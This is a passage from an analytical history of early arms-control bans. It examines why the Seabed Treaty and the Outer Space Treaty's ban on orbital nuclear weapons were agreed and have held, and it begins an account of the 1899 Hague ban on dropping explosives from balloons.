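Most of the navy's equipment was for finding submarines. SIPRI (1970), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the best-known system, Caesar, as rows of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, about 600 feet down on the Atlantic continental shelf. Cables carried the sound ashore, where computers separated the noise of a submarine from the background. Fixed equipment like this worked better than sonar on ships because the navy could spread it over long distances. Caesar was part of a wider network called the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, and it proved useful enough in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that the navy expanded it.

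According to one published estimate, the United States bought $177 million worth of underwater surveillance equipment up to 1968. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, guessed that year that the US Navy was spending about $400 million on it. The navy also had test ranges on the seabed and was designing stations where crews could live at a depth of 6,000 feet.

In October 1967 Robert Frosch, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, told a law conference that the navy wanted any new rules for the ocean to leave states free to deploy missile submarines and to put warning devices on the seabed. Two months later he told Congress that the seabed was already being used for military purposes. SIPRI judged that the 1971 treaty met the navy's demands in many ways.

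### Why the navy did not want missiles there

In the early 1960s the US Navy considered basing nuclear missiles on the ocean floor. One design put them in unmanned silos drilled into the seabed, and another put them on a vehicle that would crawl along the bottom. The navy abandoned both ideas because it already had a better option in missile submarines. By 1967 it had 41 of them, armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. Because the submarines moved, an enemy would have had to find and keep track of them to destroy them in a surprise attack.

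An enemy would need to find a silo on the seabed only once. Guards would not help much, since they would attract attention. A crawler could move, but it would run into obstacles and stir up sediment, and it would have neither a submarine's chance of escape nor a silo's protection. Robert Morse, who had run much of the navy's deep-sea programme, told the Senate in July 1969 that the Polaris fleet would be far less of a threat if it were anchored at fixed points. He said a ban on fixed systems alone might well prohibit something that had no value anyway.

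Besides being easier to find than submarines, seabed launchers would have been expensive. A memorandum enclosed with *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze) to the Director* (Nitze, 1968) shows that the Pentagon and other agencies disagreed on some points about a treaty, but agreed that most fixed systems at sea would cost more than either submarines or silos on land. They also agreed that a ban would not affect any weapon in current or projected plans. SIPRI could think of only one reason to store missiles on the seabed, which was to reload submarines during a nuclear war, and it doubted that anyone would need more missiles at that point.

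The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a treaty anyway. They argued that the Soviet Union had more than twice as much land on which to spread its missiles, while the United States had easy access to two oceans and a lead in marine engineering. A ban, in their view, would close off the environment that suited the United States best. *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (Ware, 1969) forwarded the Chiefs' April 1969 paper to the defence secretary. In that paper, they admitted that it was too early to say whether they would ever need seabed weapons, but they thought the risk to possible future programmes mattered more than the lack of current ones.

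This is the uncertainty about future value that Scharre and Lamberth describe, and here it did produce resistance to an early ban, though the resistance was weak. The Chiefs wanted to keep an option open and had no programme or budget to defend. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* told Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the Chiefs' own staff expected to lose the argument and had prepared fallback positions on the wording.

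Almost all of this evidence is American, because the Soviet Union published very little about its weapons. But it was building its own missile submarines at the time, which suggests that its navy had reached the same conclusion.

### Two drafts

Pardo brought the subject to the UN in August 1967, when he proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, traces interest in the seabed to advances in ocean technology, which raised hopes of mineral wealth and fears of undersea missile bases. The General Assembly set up a committee that December, and the arms question went to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

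In July 1968 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military use of the seabed beyond territorial waters and ending patrols by nuclear missile submarines within range of other parties' borders. Its draft treaty of 18 March 1969 dropped the limit on submarine patrols but kept the seabed ban, prohibiting bases, fortifications and any other military objects more than 12 miles from the coast. Parties could inspect each other's installations on a reciprocal basis. The American draft of 22 May banned only fixed weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms, beyond a three-mile strip, and gave parties a right to observe but not to enter.

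The Soviet draft would have outlawed the hydrophones. The Americans said openly that such devices were purely defensive and essential to their security, but they also had more general arguments for a narrow ban. They said only weapons of mass destruction could be important enough to justify the expense of putting them on the seabed. They also argued that if the treaty banned everything military, somebody would have to decide whether each object on the ocean floor was military.

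Other delegations replied that if conventional weapons had so little use there, states would lose nothing by banning them, and an exception could protect the listening devices. Canada drafted a detailed ban of this kind, covering weapons for bombarding the shore, bases for raids on another state, and devices for disrupting another state's detection equipment. SIPRI's account suggests that the Americans never really answered this argument. As a major naval power, the United States did not want to give up its freedom to use the seabed.

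The superpowers reversed their usual roles in the argument over inspection. Ware told the defence secretary that the Pentagon was giving up its long-held view that every arms control agreement should have an inspection clause. One reason was that inspectors would have to work at great depth and pressure. Another, given by the Joint Chiefs, was that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviets had little or nothing to inspect. Keeny and Halperin saw that it would look odd for the United States to ask for less inspection than the Soviets were offering.

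Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this, because the side with the secrets had the most to lose from inspectors. The Soviet delegation argued that a complete ban would make inspection easier, since no state would have military secrets left on the seabed. That would have been true only after the Americans had dismantled their listening network.

### Three miles or twelve

The American proposal to exempt only a three-mile strip would have banned weapons from more of the seabed than a wider strip would, but the reason for it had little to do with arms control. The United States recognised territorial seas of only three miles, while about 40 countries claimed 12. If 12 became the rule, more than 100 straits would fall inside territorial waters. The United States would accept a 12-mile rule in return for a guaranteed right to sail through the straits and fly over them. The issues paper that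 Smith (1969), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, sent to Kissinger sets out the case against discussing 12 miles in Geneva, which was that the Americans would be giving away their main concession before they received anything for it.

Most other countries preferred 12 miles because it would make the ban easier to check. A state that claimed 12 miles of sea could turn away foreign ships and aircraft that came to look at the seabed between three and 12 miles out. Japan, however, wanted no exempt strip, and Italy said that if the ban extended to conventional weapons, it should start only where the water was 200 metres deep.

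On 19 August 1969 the Soviet Union offered to accept a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction if the United States accepted the 12-mile zone. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, urged quick acceptance. He described the three-mile zone as apparently "non-negotiable" and warned that the Soviets might otherwise go back to demanding complete demilitarization, a popular position that embarrassed the Americans. Eight days later the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State to the Mission* (1969) informed the NATO allies that the United States would accept 12 miles. It would also accept a "right to verify", provided the negotiating record made clear that this gave nobody access to an installation.

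The two governments presented a joint draft on 7 October. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, argued that it is much harder to stop an arms race than to keep one out of a new environment, and gave Antarctica as an example. American officials had made the same argument to their allies in May, in the State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), and had assured them that the ban would not affect surveillance or missile submarines.

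Nobody outside the Soviet government knew exactly why it had changed its mind. Roshchin said that banning the most dangerous weapons was the fastest and widest solution available. SIPRI suggested that Moscow was behind in military use of the seabed and may have preferred a small restriction on the Americans to none. Both superpowers also needed to show other countries some progress on disarmament, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 asked most states to give up nuclear weapons for good, and in it the nuclear powers promised to negotiate about their own.

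In a second *Memorandum From the Director* (1969), Smith told Kissinger that the seabed was the only item on the Geneva agenda that "appears to be negotiable". The other items included a complete ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of material for bombs, both of which would have constrained existing programmes. The superpowers picked the seabed largely because agreement there would be easy. The treaty's success is therefore good evidence that states can ban weapons they do not want, but it gives little reason to think the same method would have worked on the rest of the agenda.

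### What the smaller countries changed

Most delegations thought the joint draft inadequate. Mexico pointed out that if the superpowers already considered seabed weapons too costly and contrary to their own security, each could declare that it would not deploy them, and the treaty could wait until it covered more. But nobody strongly opposed a limited ban, and the superpowers revised their text three times to meet objections.

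The first revision closed a loophole. As drafted, the ban began 12 miles out, but some countries claimed only three miles of territorial waters, so a foreign power could legally have placed nuclear weapons in the nine miles between. The final text applies the ban inside the 12-mile zone as well, with exceptions for the coastal state and for the seabed under its territorial waters. The second exception allows a nuclear power to put weapons in an ally's territorial waters if the ally agrees. The United States had wanted to keep that option since the spring, and Mexico tried unsuccessfully to remove it.

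The other changes required little of the superpowers. They gave up a veto over amendments. Sweden had asked for a binding promise of further negotiations, and Article V now commits the parties to continue talks on preventing an arms race on the seabed, but they have never agreed on another treaty under it. FAS reports that review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 all declared the seabed treaty a success, and by 1992 governments saw no need for a fourth conference.

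The General Assembly approved the final draft on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to two. Peru and El Salvador voted against, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries each claimed 200 miles of sea, which probably explains why they didn't support a treaty that set its boundary at 12. France had earlier suggested that the seabed be "non-militarized". The treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and took effect on 18 May 1972.

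### What the treaty bans and allows

Article I forbids the parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone. It also bans structures "specifically designed" to store, test or use them. The ban is closer to denuclearization than to the demilitarization of Antarctica. The American and Soviet negotiators explained in Geneva how they understood the wording, and those explanations settle several cases the text leaves unclear.

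| Banned beyond 12 miles | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles in silos or containers on the seabed | Missile submarines, even when anchored to the bottom or resting on it |
| Nuclear mines anchored to the seabed | Conventional mines |
| Crawling vehicles designed to use nuclear weapons | Hydrophones and other submarine-detection equipment |
| Launchers designed for nuclear weapons, even if they could also fire conventional ones | Manned military stations, and facilities that service nuclear-armed submarines |

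Everything in the right-hand column either existed in 1970 or was under development. None of the weapons in the left-hand column existed on the seabed, and SIPRI thought none was likely to appear there even without a treaty. SIPRI ranked the treaty well below those on Antarctica and outer space. The word "specifically" also leaves a gap, because neither superpower explained what would happen if a state built a structure for another purpose and later adapted it for nuclear weapons.

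Russia has since developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead. The treaty probably does not cover it, because the negotiators agreed to treat any vehicle that can navigate above the seabed like a ship.

### Somewhere else to put the missiles

The obvious explanation for the treaty is that the seabed had little military value. This was because both superpowers had better places to put their nuclear missiles. Those missiles were the most powerful weapons either country owned, and one fired from the ocean floor would have done as much damage as one fired from anywhere else.

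When a state has a legal substitute, its gain from undetected cheating (G in the simple model) is only the extra benefit of the forbidden option over the best permitted one, for the same money. Suppose a given sum buys missiles worth 80 in seabed silos or 95 in submarines. G is then −15, and the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Now suppose the weapon and the treaty are the same, but the state has no submarines and nowhere else to put its missiles. G rises to 80, and if the state would lose 20 if exposed, the other parties need an 80% chance of catching it.

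The treaty therefore did not reduce the number of nuclear weapons at sea. Within two months of the signing, the first American submarine armed with Poseidon missiles (unrelated to the Russian drone of the same name) went on patrol. Each missile carried several warheads that could strike separate targets. SIPRI considered it a basic mistake to treat the seabed as separate from the water above it, since the contest that mattered was between missile submarines and the forces hunting them. The seabed mattered to that contest mainly because of the hydrophones, which the treaty permitted.

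For the ban to hold, submarines also have to remain a good substitute for seabed missiles. If hydrophones and other sensors had made submarines easy to find, hidden missiles on the seabed might have started to look attractive, and the Joint Chiefs were right that the treaty would then have been an obstacle. Submarines have stayed hard to find, but not because of the treaty, and nobody can say whether the ban would have held if that had changed.

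A state without missile submarines would have no better option at sea than seabed weapons, so its G would be larger than a superpower's. The issues paper that Smith sent to Kissinger mentions "less advanced powers" that might leave crude nuclear devices on the seabed to blackmail a neighbour. It gives this risk as a reason for a treaty, although it describes China as unlikely to sign.

In Antarctica, too, states agreed to keep weapons out of one place but could still have them elsewhere. A ban on the weapons themselves would not have allowed that, so the ease of reaching these two agreements is little evidence of how states would treat such a ban.

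### Checking by looking

Under the treaty's verification procedure, any party may first observe what others do on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, as long as it does not interfere. If it has reasonable doubts, it must consult the state responsible. If the doubts remain, it notifies the other parties, and the states concerned cooperate on further steps "as may be agreed", which can include inspection. When nobody knows who owns a suspicious object, the party that found it asks the other states in the region. If they cannot identify the owner, that party may inspect the object after inviting those states to take part. A party can also ask another country or the United Nations for help, and may take a serious case to the Security Council. The procedure never gives a party the right to enter another state's installation without that state's consent.

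This is much weaker than the Antarctic right to go anywhere at any time, and the ocean is harder to see into. In an August 1968 estimate, summarised in Smith's paper, US intelligence judged that the United States could probably detect missiles under the open ocean before a substantial number were ready for use. It judged the chances considerably lower in enclosed seas and minimal for nuclear mines that operated without outside control. According to the memorandum that Nitze enclosed, American agencies also agreed that they could almost certainly spot large-scale construction but would struggle to tell what the other side was building.

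The Joint Chiefs called these capabilities inadequate, but American diplomats in Geneva drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They said a seabed missile force large enough to matter would need elaborate structures, unusual engineering and many surface ships, while one or two weapons would not be worth breaking a treaty for. The two groups disagreed less about the chance of detection than about what a state could gain from weapons that went undetected. The diplomats had the better argument, because both superpowers already had hundreds of missiles in submarines and a few more on the seabed would have changed very little.

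The intelligence estimate was also in their favour, because it predicted that a state which could no longer accept the ban would withdraw openly, probably after some secret preparation, rather than try to evade it for long. The treaty allows a party to withdraw, so inspection would have added little in such a case.

The smaller countries pressed hardest for stronger checks, even though they did not expect anyone to cheat. SIPRI thought they wanted to establish a principle of international verification for later, more important treaties. They got a reference to procedures "within the framework of the United Nations", but no organisation to carry them out.

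### Who could have broken the ban

In practice the treaty restricted only the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote it. Most other countries had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, or soon would. Britain, France and China had them, but SIPRI doubted that any of the three could put them on the seabed on a significant scale for a long time. Fewer countries could have seriously violated this ban than could have built a base in Antarctica.

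China joined in 1991. France has never joined, and its absence has done no visible harm, presumably because it too keeps its missiles at sea in submarines. The treaty has 94 parties by the usual count, but NTI's *Seabed Treaty* lists 169 ratifications, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. The difference matters little because the ban depended on two states from the start.

### Minerals and the law of the sea

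Pardo's proposal of 1967 was mainly about making the resources of the deep seabed benefit all countries, and the arms talks began as a side issue. The negotiators in Geneva tried to keep the two subjects apart. When the American delegate, James Leonard, presented the joint draft to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, he warned that an agreement might become impossible if delegates got stuck on national jurisdiction and the exploitation of resources. The treaty therefore uses the 12-mile line only for its own purposes. Article IV adds that nothing in the text supports or weakens any state's claims to the sea or the seabed, an idea the Americans took from the Antarctic Treaty.

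Commercial interests still affected the treaty's verification rules. Countries with wide continental shelves feared that foreigners would use weapons inspections to spy on oil installations or prospect for minerals. Brazil and Canada wanted coastal states to receive notice of any verification on their shelves and to take part in it. The United States refused, partly because any passing ship might then be suspected of carrying out verification. It added that nobody could mine another country's shelf in secret. The final text requires observers to respect coastal states' rights and lets those states join the consultations and any inspection that follows. The United States had a similar worry, since the paper Smith forwarded lists the loss of industrial secrets as an argument against inspection.

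The ban on nuclear weapons cost companies nothing. No firm was selling undersea missile silos, and oil drilling, mining, storage tanks and research stations all remained legal. In this respect the seabed was an easier case than Antarctica, where minerals raised the question of who owned the land.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea eventually dealt with mining by creating an International Seabed Authority to license mines beyond national jurisdiction. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under a 1980 American law, including in international waters. *High Seas Treaty to protect oceans ratified as Trump pushes mining* (Cusick, 2025) describes this campaign as advancing while other governments were completing the High Seas Treaty, a new agreement to protect marine life. The treaty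 took effect in January 2026. It does not mention mining directly, but a 2025 Mining.com article, *Oceans protection law to tighten squeeze on seabed miners*, predicted that it would strengthen opposition to seabed mining.

The dispute is about who may license mining and what damage it would do, and neither side needs to change the arms ban to get what it wants. But mining could make the ban harder to check. In 1969 the Americans could argue that heavy engineering on the deep seabed would attract attention because almost nobody did any. If mining companies bring in large machines and fleets of support ships, such activity will be a weaker sign of a violation. SIPRI had already predicted that military and civilian seabed stations might become hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe would call this a loss of distinguishability, and it is much like what happened to satellites after 1970. It would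 make little difference to a state with missile submarines, because a seabed silo would still be a worse place for a missile than a submarine, even if nobody could find the silo.

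## Outer space: a ban that held while the domain was militarized

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans much the same weapons as the seabed treaty. The deep seabed is still mostly empty, but states have launched more than 3,000 military satellites, and their armed forces now depend on them. Even so, no state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit.

### A poor place for a bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union exploded nuclear weapons in space before any treaty banned them there. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, counts five American tests between 1958 and 1962 and four Soviet ones. The largest, Starfish Prime, was a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962. It damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and the radiation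 it left made large parts of space hazardous to spacecraft for five years. Kennedy worried that more tests would endanger his astronauts. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in space, in the atmosphere and under water.

The US Air Force liked the separate idea of keeping bombs on satellites. Supporters said these weapons could reach their targets within minutes and would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought they might strengthen deterrence and blamed the public outcry against them on "intellectual laziness". But in 1958 Donald Quarles, who had doubts about the Antarctic plan that year, forbade the Air Force to consider such weapons in its planning.

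In July 1963, American intelligence agencies concluded in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (Office of the Historian, 1963) that orbital bombs would be worth very little to the Soviet Union. The Soviets could put one in orbit at any time for about $50 million. But a bomb that exploded at orbital height would do almost no blast damage on the ground, so the satellite would have to carry rockets and a heat shield to bring it down, leaving less room for the warhead. The bomb would probably land five to ten nautical miles from its target. In a low orbit, it would last about a week. Five to ten reliable weapons would cost roughly $1 billion to set up and up to $1 billion a year to maintain, compared with the $6–6.5 billion a year the Soviets were spending on all their long-range forces. The same rockets, used as ordinary missiles, could deliver as much explosive power more accurately.

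The agencies thought the most likely motive was political. A bomb overhead might frighten people as a "sword of Damocles" in a way that missiles did not, and the Soviets might even launch one to trade it for a ban. The agencies put the chance of a launch in the next year or so at less than even.

### Agreeing without inspectors

Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space in the spring of 1962. American officials at first opposed it because it did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked them to consider a ban that each side would verify by its own means. The Joint Chiefs objected that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, that the ban would set a bad precedent, and that the Soviets could develop such weapons in secret while the United States did not. Kennedy overruled them in October. The Soviet Union first demanded that the Americans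 give up their bases in Europe and Asia in return, but dropped this condition in 1963. In October 1963, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on states not to station weapons of mass destruction in space.

The Americans also wanted to protect their spy satellites, which the Soviet Union had been denouncing as illegal. By the summer of 1963 the Soviets had useful spy satellites of their own and stopped objecting. Buono calls this tacit acceptance the biggest prize. The United States gave up a weapon it did not want and kept its satellites, just as it kept its hydrophones on the seabed.

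A US policy paper published by the Office of the Historian recommended that the United States keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit only "so long as the USSR refrains", and seek a ban by treaty or tacit understanding. By January 1966 the two governments had officially assured each other that they would respect the UN resolution, so the treaty turned an existing practice into law. *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), a paper for American diplomats in Geneva, prepared them for complaints about the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a military space station the Air Force was planning.

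President Johnson proposed the treaty in May 1966, three months after a Soviet probe had landed on the Moon. His draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the Americans quickly agreed to extend it to all of space, since this did not affect their plans. Agreeing on inspection took longer. Musto writes that the United States wanted the unrestricted access it had in Antarctica, while the Soviet Union, citing safety, insisted on reciprocal visits arranged in advance. The Soviets got their way. The treaty allows visits only to bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and nobody has the right to inspect a satellite in orbit.

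Washington could accept this because it expected to detect any serious violation. A 1966 intelligence report judged that the Soviets would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to orbit bombs. There were few satellites, and military ones looked and flew differently from scientific ones. The 1963 estimate had also predicted that tests would be visible at least a year or two before the Soviets had an accurate, reliable weapon. At Senate hearings in 1967, Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance conceded that the Soviets could orbit a few bombs undetected, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. American diplomats later made the same argument about the seabed. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

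### What Article IV leaves out

The first part of Article IV, as reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, bars the parties from putting nuclear weapons or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way. The second part reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, in wording taken almost directly from the Antarctic Treaty. The article therefore demilitarizes the Moon but bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

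The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction." When a senator asked in 1967 what the term meant, the American negotiator, Arthur Goldberg, said it covered weapons with a power of annihilation comparable to that of nuclear weapons, but not conventional weapons. *Weapon of Mass Destruction*, a page from the Japanese space agency JAXA, reproduces the exchange. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that ballistic missiles may still carry nuclear warheads through space. It also mentions analysts who think the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes could rule out all weapons in space. That reading fits poorly with the text, which limits only celestial bodies to exclusively peaceful use, and with what states have done since.

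The treaty also allowed military satellites, as well as nuclear weapons for use in space if they were kept on the ground. In August 1963 Kennedy gave top priority to Project 437, under which the Air Force kept nuclear-armed missiles on a Pacific island to destroy satellites. India called it disastrous that the American draft did not cover conventional weapons. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the treaty would not hold back American military work in space and would probably lead to more of it, including research on anti-satellite weapons.

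### Almost an orbit

Less than a month after the treaty took effect, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing a way around it, a weapon he called a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (Department of Defense, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). A rocket would put a warhead on an orbital path and bring it down before it completed one circuit. The warhead could fly as low as 125 miles and approach the United States over the South Pole, a direction the main American warning radars did not cover.

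American monitoring worked as Washington had hoped. Time's *The Space Bomb* (1967) reported that officials reached their conclusion after tracking eleven launches since September 1966 in which the Soviets tried to return a payload in less than one orbit. Officials disagreed about whether the weapon broke the treaty. Some at NASA and the State Department thought it clearly did. McNamara said it did not, because it would not make a complete orbit, and the White House chose to regard it as another kind of long-range missile. The weapon was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead, which made it easy to be lenient.

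The Soviet Union stopped testing the system in 1971 and never put a live warhead in orbit. A Russian military report from 1991 attributes the slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, since ordinary missiles could get through without taking an indirect route. The treaty may have helped keep the warheads on the ground in peacetime, but the weapon was meant to be launched only in war. China tested a similar system in 2021, after the United States had deployed missile interceptors in Alaska and California.

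### When a repair craft looks like a weapon

During the 1970s, military and civilian satellites began to share orbits and take on similar tasks, which made it much harder to tell what a satellite was for. The United States and the Soviet Union also built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with others. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and from a distance the two missions may look identical until the last moment.

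The Soviets worried that the American Space Shuttle could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The second fear involved a weapon that Article IV prohibits, so the nuclear ban had also become harder to check. The Americans suspected that the Soviets would use the docking of civilian spacecraft as cover for an attack. In 1982 the CIA expected the Soviet military to use the planned Mir space station as cover for research on anti-satellite weapons and submarine detection.

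By the early 1980s, satellites also guided ships and aircraft, located targets and carried military communications, while companies sold satellite services for shipping, surveying and other industries. Military uses of orbit had become harder to distinguish from civilian ones, and satellites had become more integrated into both military operations and the economy. This combination put orbit in the dead zone for arms control.

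Satellites also became more valuable targets. Destroying one in 1967 might have deprived some intelligence analysts of information, but fifteen years later it could have disrupted an army in the field. *Garrity, Gore and colleagues*, in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory, described space as increasingly attractive to both superpowers' armed forces, even as their governments showed interest in limiting military activity there.

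### Three attempts to protect satellites

The superpowers tried three times to restrict anti-satellite weapons. The Carter administration wanted a verifiable ban, and talks began in 1978. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon, but could not find a way to prove it. They also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 soured relations.

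The second attempt came in 1981–82, when the Soviet Union made new proposals and the Reagan administration rejected them. In a 1984 report to Congress, the administration explained why it considered a comprehensive ban impossible to verify. Some systems built for other purposes could also destroy satellites, so monitors could not simply count weapons. Inspectors might be able to distinguish these systems from weapons, but they would learn too much about American military and commercial technology.

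This conclusion was convenient for Reagan. In 1983 he had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences partly based in space, and the Air Force was developing a missile to shoot down satellites. Any serious ban would have restricted both. But the Carter administration, which wanted an agreement, had run into the same problem, even though it signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while the satellite talks were failing. By then, missiles in silos were easy to distinguish from civilian rockets, but military spacecraft were still hard to distinguish from civilian ones. This suggests that verification was a real obstacle and that poor relations alone do not explain the failure.

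New talks on nuclear and space weapons opened in Geneva in March 1985. According to the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986), the Soviets wanted to ban "space-strike arms", meaning all weapons based in space and any on Earth that could hit objects in orbit. They first tried to ban scientific research too, but came to see that this demand was politically ineffective. A third effort on anti-satellite weapons, from 1987 to 1989, also failed. American officials said a ban would need on-site inspections, but they would not accept the risks of such inspections themselves. In the same years the two governments agreed on detailed inspections for missiles.

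The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did keep some conventional weapons out of orbit. It banned missile interceptors in space, along with most other missile defences, until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

States have since tried to regulate conduct. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in tests, some of which left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on states to stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Such tests are easy to see, so the rule is easy to monitor, but the resolution is not binding and allows states to keep the missiles.

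### Satellites as targets

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites and might station it in orbit, but had not yet deployed it. They linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is high. President Vladimir Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space.

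The United States and Japan then asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban in Article IV and call on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. On 24 April 2024 thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia argued that it should have covered all weapons in space. The Soviet Union had made a similar case for a complete ban for the seabed, but later accepted a narrow one. In space the narrow ban was already law, and Russia refused to reaffirm it while still claiming to comply with it.

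The suspected weapon would serve a different purpose from the bombs of 1963. An orbital bomb is still worse than a missile for destroying a city, but a nuclear explosion in orbit might be the most effective way to disable thousands of small satellites at once. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) describes how falling launch costs have led to an unprecedented number of satellites and to the military treating space as a "war-fighting domain". Shooting down a large network one satellite at a time would be slow and expensive. The radiation from a large explosion could damage many of them, along with satellites belonging to neutral countries and the attacker.

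A country that relies on satellites less than its enemy does might accept that exchange, but it would not need to keep the bomb in orbit. The Starfish Prime bomb exploded a quarter of an hour after launch, and a state could fire a similar missile today. The test ban prohibits using such a missile but not keeping it ready. A bomb already in orbit would save some time, avoid a visible launch at the start of an attack and be more frightening in peacetime. The extra gain from breaking Article IV is therefore larger than in 1967, but probably much smaller than the value of the weapon itself.

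In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors in orbit. Russia and China condemned it in a joint statement as destabilising. Article IV allows such interceptors if they are not nuclear, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned them, ended in 2002. Each interceptor would be within range of a given launch site for only a few minutes of each orbit, so the system would need hundreds or thousands of them. Cheaper launches make this more affordable. Some of the interceptors could probably also hit satellites, and other governments could not easily tell from the ground what each one was designed to do.

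### Has the ban outlasted its conditions?

On one reading of this history, a narrow ban made early can survive the loss of the conditions that made it possible. In 1967 only two countries could have put a significant nuclear force in orbit. Seven now have both nuclear weapons and rockets that can launch satellites: the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Israel and North Korea. Spacecraft have become harder to tell apart, space matters far more to armed forces, and a large space industry has grown up. The treaty is still in force, and all seven countries are parties to it. General Wheeler told the Senate in 1967 that world opinion would restrain a state considering breaking it. Putin's denial gives this some support, since a government that cared nothing for the rule would have had less reason to deny breaking it.

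The other reading is that the ban has lasted because hardly anyone has wanted the weapon. The 1963 resolution and the treaty itself followed an American judgement that orbital bombs were poor weapons. The Soviets built their fractional-orbit missile despite the treaty and lost interest when they no longer needed it. States put the military devices they did find useful into orbit, and restrictions that would have stopped them failed or were never adopted. The superpowers could not agree to ban anti-satellite weapons, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted more defences.

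The second reading fits more of the evidence, because most of the changes since 1967 affected space in general and had little to do with orbital bombs. The condition that mattered most was the bombs' low military value, which hardly changed for half a century because they remained inferior to missiles on land and in submarines. Commerce did not weaken the ban either, since no company wants to put a nuclear weapon in orbit and satellite owners have good reason to oppose one. Observability did decline, but this hardly mattered because states had so little to gain from cheating.

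Acting early still made a difference. If governments had waited until 1978 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, they would have faced the same arguments about the Shuttle and hidden payloads that defeated the anti-satellite talks, and they might have failed to agree even though neither side wanted the weapon. Because the ban already existed, neither superpower needed to prove anything new to keep it.

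The Russian programme, if American officials are right about it, is the first serious sign that a state may want to do what Article IV prohibits. If Russia does not put a warhead in orbit, the treaty may not be the reason. Russia and China, its most important partner, both have satellites to lose, and Russia can keep the same warhead on a ground-based missile.

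## Balloons and blinding lasers: early bans with no boundary to guard

The treaties on Antarctica, the seabed and outer space each protect a place, and a state can usually keep the banned weapon somewhere else. Two other early bans applied everywhere. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, and in 1995 a conference in Vienna prohibited lasers designed to blind people. The balloon ban expired after five years, and bombing from the air became an ordinary part of war. The laser ban is still in force, and no army has been shown to have used the weapon in combat.

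### Five years without bombs from balloons

Russia proposed the balloon ban in December 1898, when it circulated a programme for the first Hague conference. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907), armies had used balloons only on a small scale in earlier wars, but people were speculating a great deal about future aircraft. Free balloons went where the wind took them, and Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of attempts to restrict bombing, calls them "practically worthless for bombing purposes".

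The delegates first leaned toward a permanent ban, but an American officer, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that bombs from the balloons of 1899 would fall on soldiers and civilians alike, but that a steerable airship might one day hit a decisive target and so shorten a war. The conference therefore banned the weapon while it was useless and arranged to reconsider the ban after five years, when the technology might have improved.

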